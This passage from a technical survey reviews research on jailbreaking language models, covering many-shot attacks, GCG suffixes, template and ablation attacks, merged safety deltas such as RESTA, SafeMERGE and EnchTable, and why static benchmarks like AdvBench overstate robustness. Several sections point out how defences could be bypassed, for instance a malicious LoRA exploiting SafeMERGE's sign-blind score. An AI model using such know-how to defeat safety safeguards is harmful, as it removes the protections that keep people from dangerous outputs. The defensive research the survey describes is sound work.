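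Delaying the attack can still be enough if the context window is short. At roughly 128 tokens per example, 400 examples take about 50,000 tokens. After three doublings of C, reaching 37% would take 64 times the original number of examples, or 6,400, which is about 800,000 tokens. But an attacker can also lower C by adding a second jailbreak. When Anil and colleagues combined the examples with a simple jailbreak, an instruction to begin the reply agreeably, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tried. Adding a GCG suffix helped the attack greatly with no examples but much less with many.

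Raising K would be a more lasting defence. With K = 5, the probability in this example could never exceed e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in K during training.

### How examples outweigh refusal training

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as if it were working out which kind of text it is reading. Before any examples, it gives harmful behaviour some prior probability. Each example then shifts the odds:

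odds after n examples = prior odds × (P₊ / P₋)^(kn)

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of an example under harmful and safe behaviour, and k measures how efficiently the model learns. If the prior odds of harmful behaviour are one to a million and each example doubles them, twenty examples make harmful behaviour about as likely as safe behaviour. If safety training cuts the prior odds a thousandfold, to one to a billion, the attacker needs thirty examples, only ten more. This forecast is more pessimistic than the power law's.

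It is unclear which law is right. Across seven chat models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average fitting error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both laws imply the same weakness, which Arora and colleagues observed when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still overcame it. In small models trained from scratch, light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, while heavier fine-tuning also suppressed learning from the examples. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to suppress this learning. More extensive fine-tuning than usual may therefore be able to change the slope.

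*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) connects this account to attacks on activations. Steering towards a behaviour shifted the learning curve left, so the model needed fewer examples to adopt it, and steering away shifted the curve right. An attacker who has the weights could presumably replace some of the examples with steering.

Another account describes the prompt as a temporary change to the weights. Suppose a layer W would normally receive the input x, and the examples change that input to x + d. Then

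W(x + d) = [W + (Wd)xᵀ / ‖x‖²]x

The added term has rank one, like the smallest LoRA, and disappears when the conversation ends. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that the examples act like fine-tuning on the same harmful answers. The identity alone can't establish this, because it holds for any change in the input. Their derivation also starts by writing the prompt's effect as a fine-tuning step, so it is more an interpretation than a proof.

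### Training on many-shot attacks

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did flatten the slope. They fine-tuned all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. These included many-shot attacks, each followed by a good answer, as well as ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles. Each attack contained either 8 to 49 harmful dialogues or up to 65 dialogues in which the assistant insulted the user. Half of the attacks used invented speaker labels.

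These labels matter because a provider can strip the model's real speaker markers from a user's text (input sanitisation), which forces the attacker to invent substitutes. The table shows the average share of answers that two language-model judges rated inappropriate. The prompts contained 28 examples for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others.

| Test set | Original | Fine-tuned | Original, sanitised | Fine-tuned, sanitised |
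|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, training source | 45% | 2% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21.5% | 4% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 1.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning added 17.5 to 95 percentage points of protection when attackers could use the real markers. With sanitisation, fine-tuning helped only against insults, because the original model already resisted the other attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model is too small to fully understand the invented labels. If so, sanitisation would protect larger models less.

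Further examples stopped making the harmful answers more likely on three of the four test sets, but continued to do so slowly on the first. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on that set would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, so an attack of that length may well be practical.

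Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this change in slope, which Anil and colleagues' training did not produce, to the invented labels in their data. Attack length could also explain it. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks about as long as those in their tests, whereas Anil and colleagues tested with three times as many examples as they had used in training. The change may therefore hold only up to the trained length.

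In a test of ordinary in-context learning, the fine-tuned model learned to label ones and zeros as odd and even from up to 64 examples as well as the original did. The test was narrow, and the number puzzles in the training data may have helped. The fine-tuned model's MT-Bench scores hardly changed, and it made fewer needless refusals. In long harmless conversations, however, judges preferred the original model's replies. On real chats, one judge chose the original 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this preference to a change in style.

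They also tried activation steering to help the model distinguish its own words from the user's. The vectors either had no effect or also disrupted normal in-context learning. They succeeded with full fine-tuning, so it remains to be shown that a low-rank adapter can flatten the slope in the same way.

### Length without harmful examples

Part of the danger may come from the prompt's length rather than the content of the examples. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests. They filled the same 128,000-token window with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the length of the prompt. Meaningless placeholder text also worked, and on the Llama models harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones.

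As length increased, success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and rose again near the maximum. *PANDAS* (2025), which introduces a stronger version of the attack, likewise found no consistent gain from adding examples on models with about 8 billion parameters. It suggests that small models may make poor use of long prompts, or that their safety training may have covered attacks of a particular length.

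These findings do not refute the power law. Most of Kim and colleagues' prompts opened with an instruction that was itself a jailbreak. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The experiments therefore show mainly that length weakens a model's resistance to a second attack. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports a similar weakness when the filler is harmless text on the same topic as the request, and finds that the request's position affects whether the attack succeeds.

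Anyone testing an adapter therefore needs a control condition that uses harmless text of the same length as the attack. Without this control, a failure caused by length could look like one caused by the examples.

### Whether an adapter still responds

An adapter trained on short dialogues might not respond to a harmful request that comes after hundreds of examples. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. If a long context moves the request's activations far enough from those in the training data, the factor aᵀx that triggers a rank-one update shrinks and the adapter adds little.

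Chen and colleagues observed this movement in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept one harmful request fixed, increased the number of harmful examples before it, and projected the final activations onto two directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. With one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and lay on the harmless side with 16. An added safety adapter might have slowed the movement, but neither model had one.

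Sheshadri and colleagues report evidence against the hypothesis in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They trained Llama-3-8B on single harmful requests, then attacked it with many-shot prompts combined with GCG. The attack's success rate fell from 16.5% to 3.3% after refusal training, and to 0.0% when they added adversarial training on embeddings and activations. Training on short prompts can therefore carry over to longer ones. They mention LoRA only in their experiments on removing knowledge, so this is not evidence about adapters.

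The adapter might also respond at full strength and still fail, because enough examples eventually outweigh its constant effect. Measuring aᵀx at the final request as the number of examples grows would distinguish the two explanations. If aᵀx falls, the adapter needs training on longer prompts. If it holds steady while the model complies, the adapter has only raised the starting point of the curve.

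### Results on newer models

Chen and colleagues also measured many-shot attacks on more recent models, with and without defences. MTSA and MUSE train models to be safe in long conversations. SafeEnd, Chen and colleagues' own method, does not change the model's weights. It adds one fixed dialogue after the user's request, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench.

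| Model | No defence | MTSA | MUSE | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | – | – | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | – | – | 4.2% |

The two training methods lowered the attack's success rate by 23 to 38.5 points, but the attack still worked on at least one request in seven. MUSE also raised Llama's rate of needless refusals on XSTest from 9% to 28%. The number of examples used in the attack is uncertain. The paper labels these results as using 32 examples, but elsewhere gives the same undefended success rates for 64 examples on Llama and 256 on Qwen.

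SafeEnd did much better, and the position of its refusal mattered. On Llama, the same refusal lowered the attack's success rate only to 58.0% at the start of the prompt and 42.5% in the middle. Order should not matter so much if the examples and the refusal simply contributed opposing updates that added up, as Chen and colleagues propose. Anil and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Claude 2.0 with 205 examples. Refusals placed before the attack lowered its success rate from 61% to 54%, while warnings on both sides of it lowered the rate to 2%. Chen and colleagues used only attacks that predate SafeEnd, so none targets the added refusal.

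The low rates for GPT-4o and Gemini are specific to this attack, since a gradually escalating conversation succeeded 46.0% of the time on GPT-4o. Adding examples also kept raising the success rate on newer models, which reached 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3 with 256 examples. At about 128 tokens each, those examples take up only 33,000 tokens, so an attacker has room for many more.

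## Merged safety deltas under attack

Fine-tuning a chat model on an ordinary task, such as coding, often weakens its refusals. Developers can restore them by adding a weight difference taken from a safer model, without retraining the task model. Three methods do this, and all can greatly reduce harmful answers to plain questions. There is less evidence about adaptive attacks, and most of it comes from merges that add an ordinary skill to a safe model instead of adding safety.

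### Adding safety back to a fine-tuned model

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed the simplest method, RESTA. They fine-tune a copy of the aligned chat model on a small set of harmful questions with compliant answers, and subtract its weights from the original's to get a safety vector:

δ = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

If θ_task is the model after task training, the repaired model is

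θ_new = θ_task + γδ

The reasoning is that task training changes the weights usefully but also shifts them by −λδ, which weakens refusal. Adding γδ leaves a net shift of (γ − λ)δ, so the repair is exact when γ = λ. Developers can't observe λ directly, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for every task.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it for five tasks, both with LoRAs and in full. GPT-4 judged the answers to plain harmful questions, including 200 from AdvBench. Averaged over three question sets, RESTA reduced harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in the LoRA models and from 9.2% to about 1.5% in the fully fine-tuned models. On a fourth set, CatQA, it reduced them from 33.6% to 12.2% in the LoRA models and from 22.2% to 4.3% in the fully fine-tuned models, compared with 2.2% for the original chat model. RESTA therefore repaired the LoRA models less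 completely. Anyone who has the weights can also undo the repair by fine-tuning on harmful answers, the same kind of training that Bhardwaj and colleagues used to obtain δ.

SafeMERGE changes only some layers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, train a second LoRA on safe answers and blend it into the task LoRA where the task LoRA seems to have departed from safe behaviour. For each layer, they compute V = W_aligned − W_unaligned, usually from the chat and base versions of the model, and then

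C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F and ρ = cos(ΔW_task, CΔW_task)

where ΔW_task is the task LoRA's update. If ρ is below a threshold, the new update is

ΔW_new = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

Otherwise the layer keeps its task update. Suppose V has a single output direction v, and a task update writes 3 units along v and 4 units at right angles to it. Then ρ = 3/5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would trigger blending.

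The measure ρ ignores the sign of an update and can never be negative, although Djuhera and colleagues describe low scores as a sign of updates that are perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction. An update of −5 units along v, which directly undoes the safety training, therefore scores 1, the maximum, and stays in place. Ordinary fine-tuning may rarely produce such an update by accident, but someone supplying a malicious task LoRA could aim for one.

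Djuhera and colleagues tested SafeMERGE on two Llama and two Qwen models fine-tuned on school maths and on medical questions. On Llama-3.1-8B after maths training, it reduced harmful answers to one set of plain requests from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original chat model's 11.3%. RESTA reached 11.9% but lost most of the gain in maths, scoring 74.2% against SafeMERGE's 78.5%. Choosing layers by the size of their change rather than ρ gave 17.4% harmful answers and a maths score of only 42.1%, so ρ is useful despite its blind spot.

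EnchTable, from Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, also gets its safety vector by training an aligned model on harmful answers. During this training it replaces the model f with a linear approximation around the aligned weights:

f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ_aligned) + (θ* − θ_aligned)ᵀ∇f(x; θ_aligned)

The aim is a vector Δ = θ_aligned − θ* that interferes less with other abilities. If T is the task vector, EnchTable scales Δ to match it and then adds it to each layer i:

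α = β‖T‖ / ‖Δ‖

θ_new,i = θ_task,i + α·e^(−s_i)·Δ_i

The score s_i is higher when the main directions of the two updates overlap more, so layers with more interference receive less of the safety vector. With the default β = 0.1, the added safety update is at most a tenth the size of the task update. In a test on a coding model, the full method reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 80.2% to 2.9%. Without the linear approximation, the rate fell only to 63.7%, and without the scaling it did not fall.

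The table shows average unsafe rates on four sets of plain harmful questions. Wu and colleagues ran both methods, and the EnchTable figures are for the version that edits only attention layers.

| Fine-tuned model | No repair | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.3% |
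| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 32.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B, general and code | 64.8% | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, code, trained with a LoRA | 27.3% | 27.6% | 5.1% |

RESTA made the medical model less safe and had almost no effect on two others. A fixed γ may work poorly for some models, and RESTA's inventors might have tuned it better. Still, the results show that a safety vector can repair one model and fail on another, even on plain questions.

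### EnchTable under jailbreaks

EnchTable is the only one of the three methods whose inventors reported results under jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues tried ten jailbreaks on the code, maths and medical models. Eight were fixed rewordings, such as slang, role play and persuasion, and EnchTable gave substantial protection against these. With slang, role play or misspellings, the unrepaired models often gave unsafe answers more than 40% of the time, and EnchTable kept the rate below 10%. Persuasion was a more effective attack. When prompts misrepresented the purpose of a request, the code and maths models gave unsafe answers over 80% of the time without repair and 25% to 45% of the time with EnchTable, compared with about 60% for the official Llama chat model.

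The ninth attack, ICA, places an example of a compliant answer before the request. Wu and colleagues used one example, far fewer than a many-shot attack uses. The tenth, DRA, is the only attack they class as dynamic. It disguises a harmful request, gets the model to reconstruct it, and revises the prompt over up to 20 rounds. EnchTable's unsafe rate was near zero under both attacks, but the official chat model also did well, so these were weak tests.

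The scoring probably also made the defence look stronger than it was. For ICA and DRA, Wu and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the answer contained a stock refusal phrase, and their list included "However", "illegal" and "do not". A detailed harmful answer could easily contain one of these. They didn't try a gradient search, prefilling or any attack on the model's activations.

### SkillSafe-Bench

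In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested merged models under stronger attacks. Their benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench (August 2026), mostly covers cases where a developer merges a new skill into a safe model, which is the opposite of RESTA. It shows how much of the model's existing resistance survives the merge.

Ma and colleagues built 120 merged models from three chat models, two task vectors, four merging methods and five merging strengths λ. One task vector came from a LoRA trained on maths, and the other from an "uncensored" model made by ablating the refusal direction. They sent every merged model 400 HarmBench requests as written. They then ran GCG on 18 of the merged models and the three originals, using 50 of the requests and 100 search steps instead of the usual 500.

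An attack counted as a success only if two judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, both classified the answer as harmful. This rule matched the researchers' hand labels on 84 of 100 answers. The table gives results on the 50 requests, with λ = 0.6 for the merged models.

| Model | Version | Plain requests | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 24% | 48% |
| | Maths merge | 10% | 28% |
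| | Uncensored merge | 52% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 20% | 22% |
| | Maths merge | 6% | 12% |
| | Uncensored merge | 30% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 50% | 50% |
| | Maths merge | 64% | 54% |
| | Uncensored merge | 58% | 68% |

The Qwen and Llama maths merges look similarly safe when harmful requests are asked plainly, but GCG raises the attack success rate to 28% on the Qwen merge and only 12% on the Llama merge. On Qwen, GCG succeeded on eight requests that had failed when asked plainly and failed on none that had succeeded, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. The difference between the two merges under GCG is less certain because it is only 14 successes compared with 6.

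Other attacks support the same ranking. With the full 500 steps, GCG reached 40% on the Qwen maths merge and stayed at 12% on the Llama one. PAIR, run with a small attacking model, succeeded 16% of the time on Qwen and 8% on Llama. Ma and colleagues also tried six well-known jailbreak templates on each request and kept the answer that looked least like a refusal. These succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests for Qwen's maths merges and 22% to 24% for Llama's. The templates are fixed, so the difference appears even when the attacker doesn't adapt to the model.

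These results don't show that adding maths made Qwen easier to attack, since the original Qwen did worse under GCG than its maths merge (48% compared with 28%). They also don't show that maths training improves safety. Ma and colleagues traced much of the apparent improvement on plain requests to copyright requests, where their judges had wrongly flagged answers that reproduced no protected text. Without the copyright requests, the average rise from plain requests to GCG across Qwen's maths merges was 25 points instead of 17, so the judging errors had hidden part of the weakness.

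Ma and colleagues extended the test to three more models, using the same maths merge at λ = 0.6. For these models, they used the full set of 400 plain requests.

| Model | Version | Plain requests | Templates | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 2% | 64% | 0% |
| | Maths merge | 2% | 60% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 8% | 54% | 20% |
| | Maths merge | 14% | 70% | 10% |
| Phi-4-mini | Original | 12% | 16% | 28% |
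| | Maths merge | 14% | 14% | 32% |

Gemma is the safest model on plain requests, but templates succeed on 60% of requests against its maths merge. This weakness was present before merging, when the rate was 64%. Merging may have weakened the larger Qwen, whose rate under templates rose from 54% to 70%, but the difference is only eight requests.

The two attacks also rank the models in opposite orders. Gemma looks almost immune to GCG but very weak against templates, while Phi-4-mini does better against templates. Ma and colleagues attribute Gemma's low GCG score to the short search. With that search alone, Gemma's merge would have looked like the most robust of the three.

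The choice of merging method made little difference. On the full set of plain requests, the four methods generally gave success rates within 3.5 points of one another for the same model, skill and strength. The task vector and the model receiving it mattered more. The uncensored vector at full strength raised the success rate of plain requests on Qwen from about 20% to 60%. On Mistral, even the maths vector raised it from 48% to 65%.

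### The safety subspace and SubSafe-Merge

Ma and colleagues tried to identify harmful task vectors from the weights alone. They subtract the weights of an abliterated model from those of the original, and in each layer take the k strongest output directions of the difference. These directions, the columns of a matrix U, form the safety subspace. The overlap of a task vector τ with it is

‖UUᵀτ‖² / ‖τ‖²

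An update that writes 3 units inside the subspace and 4 outside it has an overlap of 9/25, or 0.36. One test of whether the subspace matters for refusal was to remove its strongest direction from Qwen's weights. Success on plain requests rose from 20% to 64%, while the model's maths and general knowledge scores fell by only about a point each.

The uncensored task vector had an overlap of 0.99 with the subspace, and task vectors for maths, code, medicine, finance and law had overlaps of about 0.001. The first figure had to be high because the uncensored vector came from the same ablation recipe as the subspace. The low figures are unsurprising too, since any unrelated update would score very low, as with the LoRA directions that Mou and colleagues compared.

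SubSafe-Merge removes the overlapping part before merging:

θ_new = θ_base + λ(τ − UUᵀτ)

Like SafeAnchor, it protects refusal with the same projection that ablation uses. The table shows the result for the uncensored vector at λ = 0.6. The plain-request results cover all 400 requests, and the GCG results cover the subset of 50.

| Model | Version | Plain requests | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 19.5% | 48% |
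| | Ordinary merge | 46.0% | 54% |
| | SubSafe-Merge | 18.2% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 17.0% | 22% |
| | Ordinary merge | 30.7% | 34% |
| | SubSafe-Merge | 18.0% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 48.3% | 50% |
| | Ordinary merge | 59.0% | 68% |
| | SubSafe-Merge | 48.0% | 66% |

On Qwen and Llama, SubSafe-Merge restores the original behaviour on plain requests and lowers GCG's success rate by 18 points, with almost no change in maths ability. On Mistral, it repairs the answers to plain requests but leaves GCG's success rate almost unchanged. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's existing weakness, since a repair can't be expected to make a model more robust than the original. However, GCG's success rate on the repaired Mistral is 66%, 16 points higher than on the original, which the existing weakness doesn't fully explain.

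The gain on Qwen also depends on the attack. Template attacks succeeded 76% of the time against the original model, 72% against the ordinary merge and 76% against SubSafe-Merge. The original was already so vulnerable that adding the uncensored vector did no further damage for SubSafe-Merge to repair.

SubSafe-Merge fails when the harmful update lies outside the subspace. Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with a model trained not to refuse, using ordinary fine-tuning and preference training. This donor's update had an overlap of only 0.001 with the subspace, the same as the maths vector. Merging raised the attack success rate from 20% to 47% on plain requests and from 48% to 62% under GCG. SubSafe-Merge lowered these rates only to 45% and 60%. Another donor, made with a different ablation recipe, had an overlap of 0.32. For the merge with this donor, SubSafe-Merge lowered the success rate on plain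 requests from 62% to 42% but didn't help against GCG.

Of six public uncensored or abliterated Qwen models surveyed, five answered between 42% and 68% of plain harmful requests, but only the one that shared the subspace's recipe had a high overlap with it. An attacker could get a harmful task vector past this check by using another recipe. Sending harmful requests to the donor model would have caught all five.

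Ma and colleagues also compared SubSafe-Merge with SafeMERGE, using Qwen and the original uncensored vector. GCG succeeded 24% of the time against SafeMERGE and 36% against SubSafe-Merge, but a statistical test found no clear difference. Template attacks succeeded 74% of the time against SafeMERGE and 76% against SubSafe-Merge. Ma and colleagues suspect that SafeMERGE merely made the short GCG search harder, and point out that a merge is unlikely to be twice as robust as the model it came from. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the 36% GCG success rate against their own method, SubSafe-Merge.

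The comparison is weak evidence about the original SafeMERGE because Ma and colleagues used a simplified version. Theirs sets a layer's update to zero when too much of it lies inside the safety subspace. The original, by Djuhera and colleagues, acts when too little of the update lies along the safety directions, and it blends in a safe LoRA instead of deleting the update. Given the blind spot in ρ, the original might have left the uncensored vector largely unchanged.

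### One suffix for a family of merged models

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* that keeping a merged model private offers little protection from suffix attacks if the attacker knows which public model it came from, even though the attacker can't search on the merge directly. They fine-tuned six chat models on five harmless tasks each and merged the results in pairs. Suffixes found without access to the target merge worked on 61% to 89% of attempts, depending on the original model, while the same requests without a suffix never worked. Each suffix is made for one harmful request, and "single" in the title refers to its use across many models.

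The result held for six merging methods and at several levels of numerical precision. Suffixes transferred much less well to merges built on a different base model. Two people who read 50 of the answers the judge had counted as harmful found specific harmful content in 68% and vaguer engagement with the request in the rest.

Zhe and colleagues argue that merging exposes weaknesses that the models share because of their common origin. They cite the suffixes' lower success rate on unmerged fine-tuned models, between 27% and 51%. But they had searched for the suffixes using other merged models from the same family, so the suffixes may have suited merged targets better. Searching on unmerged models would help separate the two explanations.

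They also tested several defences. The table shows the attack's average success rate.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% |
| Refusal examples in one model before merging | 63.5% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Training to identify intent before merging | 55.2% | 57.9% | 67.5% |
| Safety-aware choice of merging strengths | 63.2% | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| Refusal training after merging | 18.4% | 15.6% | 20.7% |

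The second row comes closest to testing a merged safety delta. One of the two models in each merge had been trained on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, so its task vector included the effects of that training. This training lowered the attack's success rate by only 2 to 6 points. Adjusting the merging strengths for safety, the only defence that acts during the merge, did no better. Training a model to identify the user's intent helped more, but how much is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 47.4% and 42.4% for the last two models.

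Refusal training after the merge was much more effective, lowering the attack's success rate by 47 to 57 points. The training used 1,000 of the attack's prompts, each paired with a refusal, so the defender had adapted to the attacker. Zhe and colleagues don't report running a new search against the retrained models, or say how often those models refused harmless requests.

### Merging with a critic

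Merging can also strengthen a defence. Gallego (2024), in *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, had a model write an answer, criticise it for harmful content, and rewrite it using the criticism. To improve the criticism, Gallego merged the model with Prometheus, a version of it trained to judge answers:

θ_merged = ½θ_chat + ½θ_critic

The table shows attack success rates for jailbreak prompts collected from internet forums and combined with AdvBench requests. Mixtral-8x7B is a larger model from the same developer as Mistral-7B.

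| Defence | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| Merging alone | 88% | 79% |
| Self-critique alone | 79% | 10% |
| Self-critique with a separate critic model | 54% | 4% |
| Merging and self-critique | 21% | 0% |

Merging alone barely helped Mistral and made Mixtral worse. But merging combined with self-critique lowered Mistral's rate by a further 58 points. The critic's weights help the model notice and correct a harmful answer after writing one, but they don't seem to make it refuse more often. The merge did not reduce general ability, and Mistral's average score on six standard tests rose from 55.0 to 60.6.

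An attacker who runs the model locally can skip the critique and take the first answer, which brings the attack success rate back to 88% on Mistral. Gallego therefore also trained the behaviour into the weights, using a LoRA trained on pairs of original and revised answers to 468 attack prompts, with the revised answer preferred, so that the model could give a safe answer on the first try.

| Attack | LoRA on original Mistral-7B | LoRA on merged Mistral-7B |
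|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates used in training | 2% | 2% |
| New jailbreak templates | 6% | 2% |
| One example of a compliant answer | 10% | 2% |

This is an ordinary safety adapter, and most of its benefit didn't depend on the merge. Without the merge, the adapter cut the attack success rate on familiar templates to 2%, and the merge helped mainly with unfamiliar attacks. All of these attacks were fixed prompts, so it is unknown whether the merged model's advantage would survive a search for attacks on the adapter itself.

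## Why static benchmarks miss these attacks

Many safety updates do very well on fixed prompts and much worse against an attacker who can search for a prompt, prefill an answer or edit activations. The simplest fixed test counts refusals to a list of plain harmful requests. The best-known list is AdvBench, released with the GCG attack in 2023.

### What AdvBench measures

AdvBench contains 520 requests written by a language model. Their harmful purpose is explicit, and they are often repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions, about 5% of the set. Some are also confused, such as one in which "eco-terrorism" seems to mean terrorism against the environment.

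Early studies counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a phrase from a list of known refusals, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. This method ignores everything after the opening words.

Refusal training pairs plain harmful requests with refusals. AdvBench sends almost the same kind of requests and, under the early scoring, checks whether the answer begins with a refusal. A good score shows that the training worked on inputs like its own. It gives little information about the rest of the answer, and Qi and colleagues found that safety training barely changes that part.

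A static test also holds constant the text around the request, the first words of the answer and the activations, which are what the five attacks change. An adapter could therefore refuse all 520 requests and still add no protection against any of these attacks.

### Same requests, different attacks

An adaptive attack can also start from AdvBench requests. When Kuo and colleagues used them to test the safeguard SEAM, the attack success rate was 0% on the plain requests and 96% after ablation. The requests were the same, so the ablation accounts for the whole difference.

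*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of attack matters. The benchmark has 100 distinct harmful requests that can be answered in text, and 100 harmless requests on matching topics. The table gives success rates for four attacks on two models. One of the attacks, a random search, starts from a hand-written template.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B |
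|---|---|---|
| Popular jailbreak template | 90% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% |

An evaluator who stopped after three attacks would have called Llama-2 almost unbreakable. The model was cautious, refusing more than 60% of the harmless requests. More computation would not necessarily have exposed the weakness. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request, while the random search needed 25 on average, not counting the work of designing the template and finding a good starting suffix.

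Reusing old attack prompts can be just as misleading. SmoothLLM is a defence that runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt. When Chao and colleagues defended Llama-2 with it and reused the prompts that random search had found, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 0%. They point out that this is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because nobody had searched for prompts that work against SmoothLLM.

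### What adapter and merging papers tested

The table covers the main tests of safety adapters and merged safety deltas described so far. The last column lists attacks that the researchers optimised or measured on the defended model itself.

| Work | Safety update | Fixed tests | Main attacks fitted to the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Refusal LoRA | Plain requests | None |
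| Mou and colleagues | LoRA trained on jailbreaks | Two sets of jailbreak prompts | None |
| Chua and colleagues | Refusal LoRA and HARC | 100 prompts per jailbreak | None |
| Gallego | LoRA on original and merged models | Jailbreak templates | None |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues (RESTA) | Merged safety vector | Plain requests | None |
| Djuhera and colleagues (SafeMERGE) | Merged safety LoRA | Plain requests | None |
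| Wu and colleagues (EnchTable) | Merged safety vector | Plain requests, nine jailbreaks | One jailbreak that revises its prompt |
| Zou and colleagues | Circuit-breaker LoRA | Plain requests, prefilling | GCG, embedding attack |
| *MIXAT* | Adversarially trained LoRA | Plain requests | GCG, PAIR |
| Xie and colleagues | Refusal LoRA and DeepRefusal | Plain requests | Ablation |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Several merged LoRAs | Plain requests | Ablation |

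Two of these papers explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their scope. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that stopping them usually takes something beyond refusal training, such as an input filter or a separate classifier. Relying on those is reasonable for a company that hosts its own model, but it doesn't help with open weights, where the attacker can leave the filter out.

Djuhera and colleagues left out jailbreak tests because they wanted to study the safety that a model loses through harmless fine-tuning, and because such tests would have needed separate attack software and closer checking of answers. They repeated their scoring with a second judge, ShieldGemma-9B, and found the same trends as with Llama-Guard-3-8B, but this checks only the scoring. Their ranking of SafeMERGE above RESTA and other methods applies to plain requests, and nobody knows whether it would hold under attack.

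Most of the merging results have this limitation. SkillSafe-Bench does run GCG on merged models, but mainly on merges that add an ordinary skill.

### What a perfect score can show

Suppose a defended checkpoint refuses all 520 AdvBench requests. If its true failure rate on requests of this kind is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^520

The chance of seeing no failures in 520 independent prompts drops to 5% when the failure rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or about 0.0057. An evaluator who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

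The upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect score applies only to similar requests sent in the same way. It also assumes that the 520 requests are independent tests, which is doubtful because their themes repeat. If they amounted to 50 independent tests, the bound would rise to 5.8%. Even if all 520 were independent, a judge that caught only half of the harmful answers would raise the bound to about 1.1%.

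Even a low failure rate gives little protection against repeated attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87

An evaluator who sent each request once would report a 2% attack success rate, but an attacker who spent an afternoon retrying would get the answer 87% of the time. A model with a failure rate at the 0.57% limit would have a 5% chance of passing all 520 tests, so an attacker who tried one request 520 times would have a 95% chance of success.

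Real attack attempts are rarely independent. Repeating them helps an attacker less than the formula predicts when a few requests account for most of the successes, but it can help more when the attacker learns from failures.

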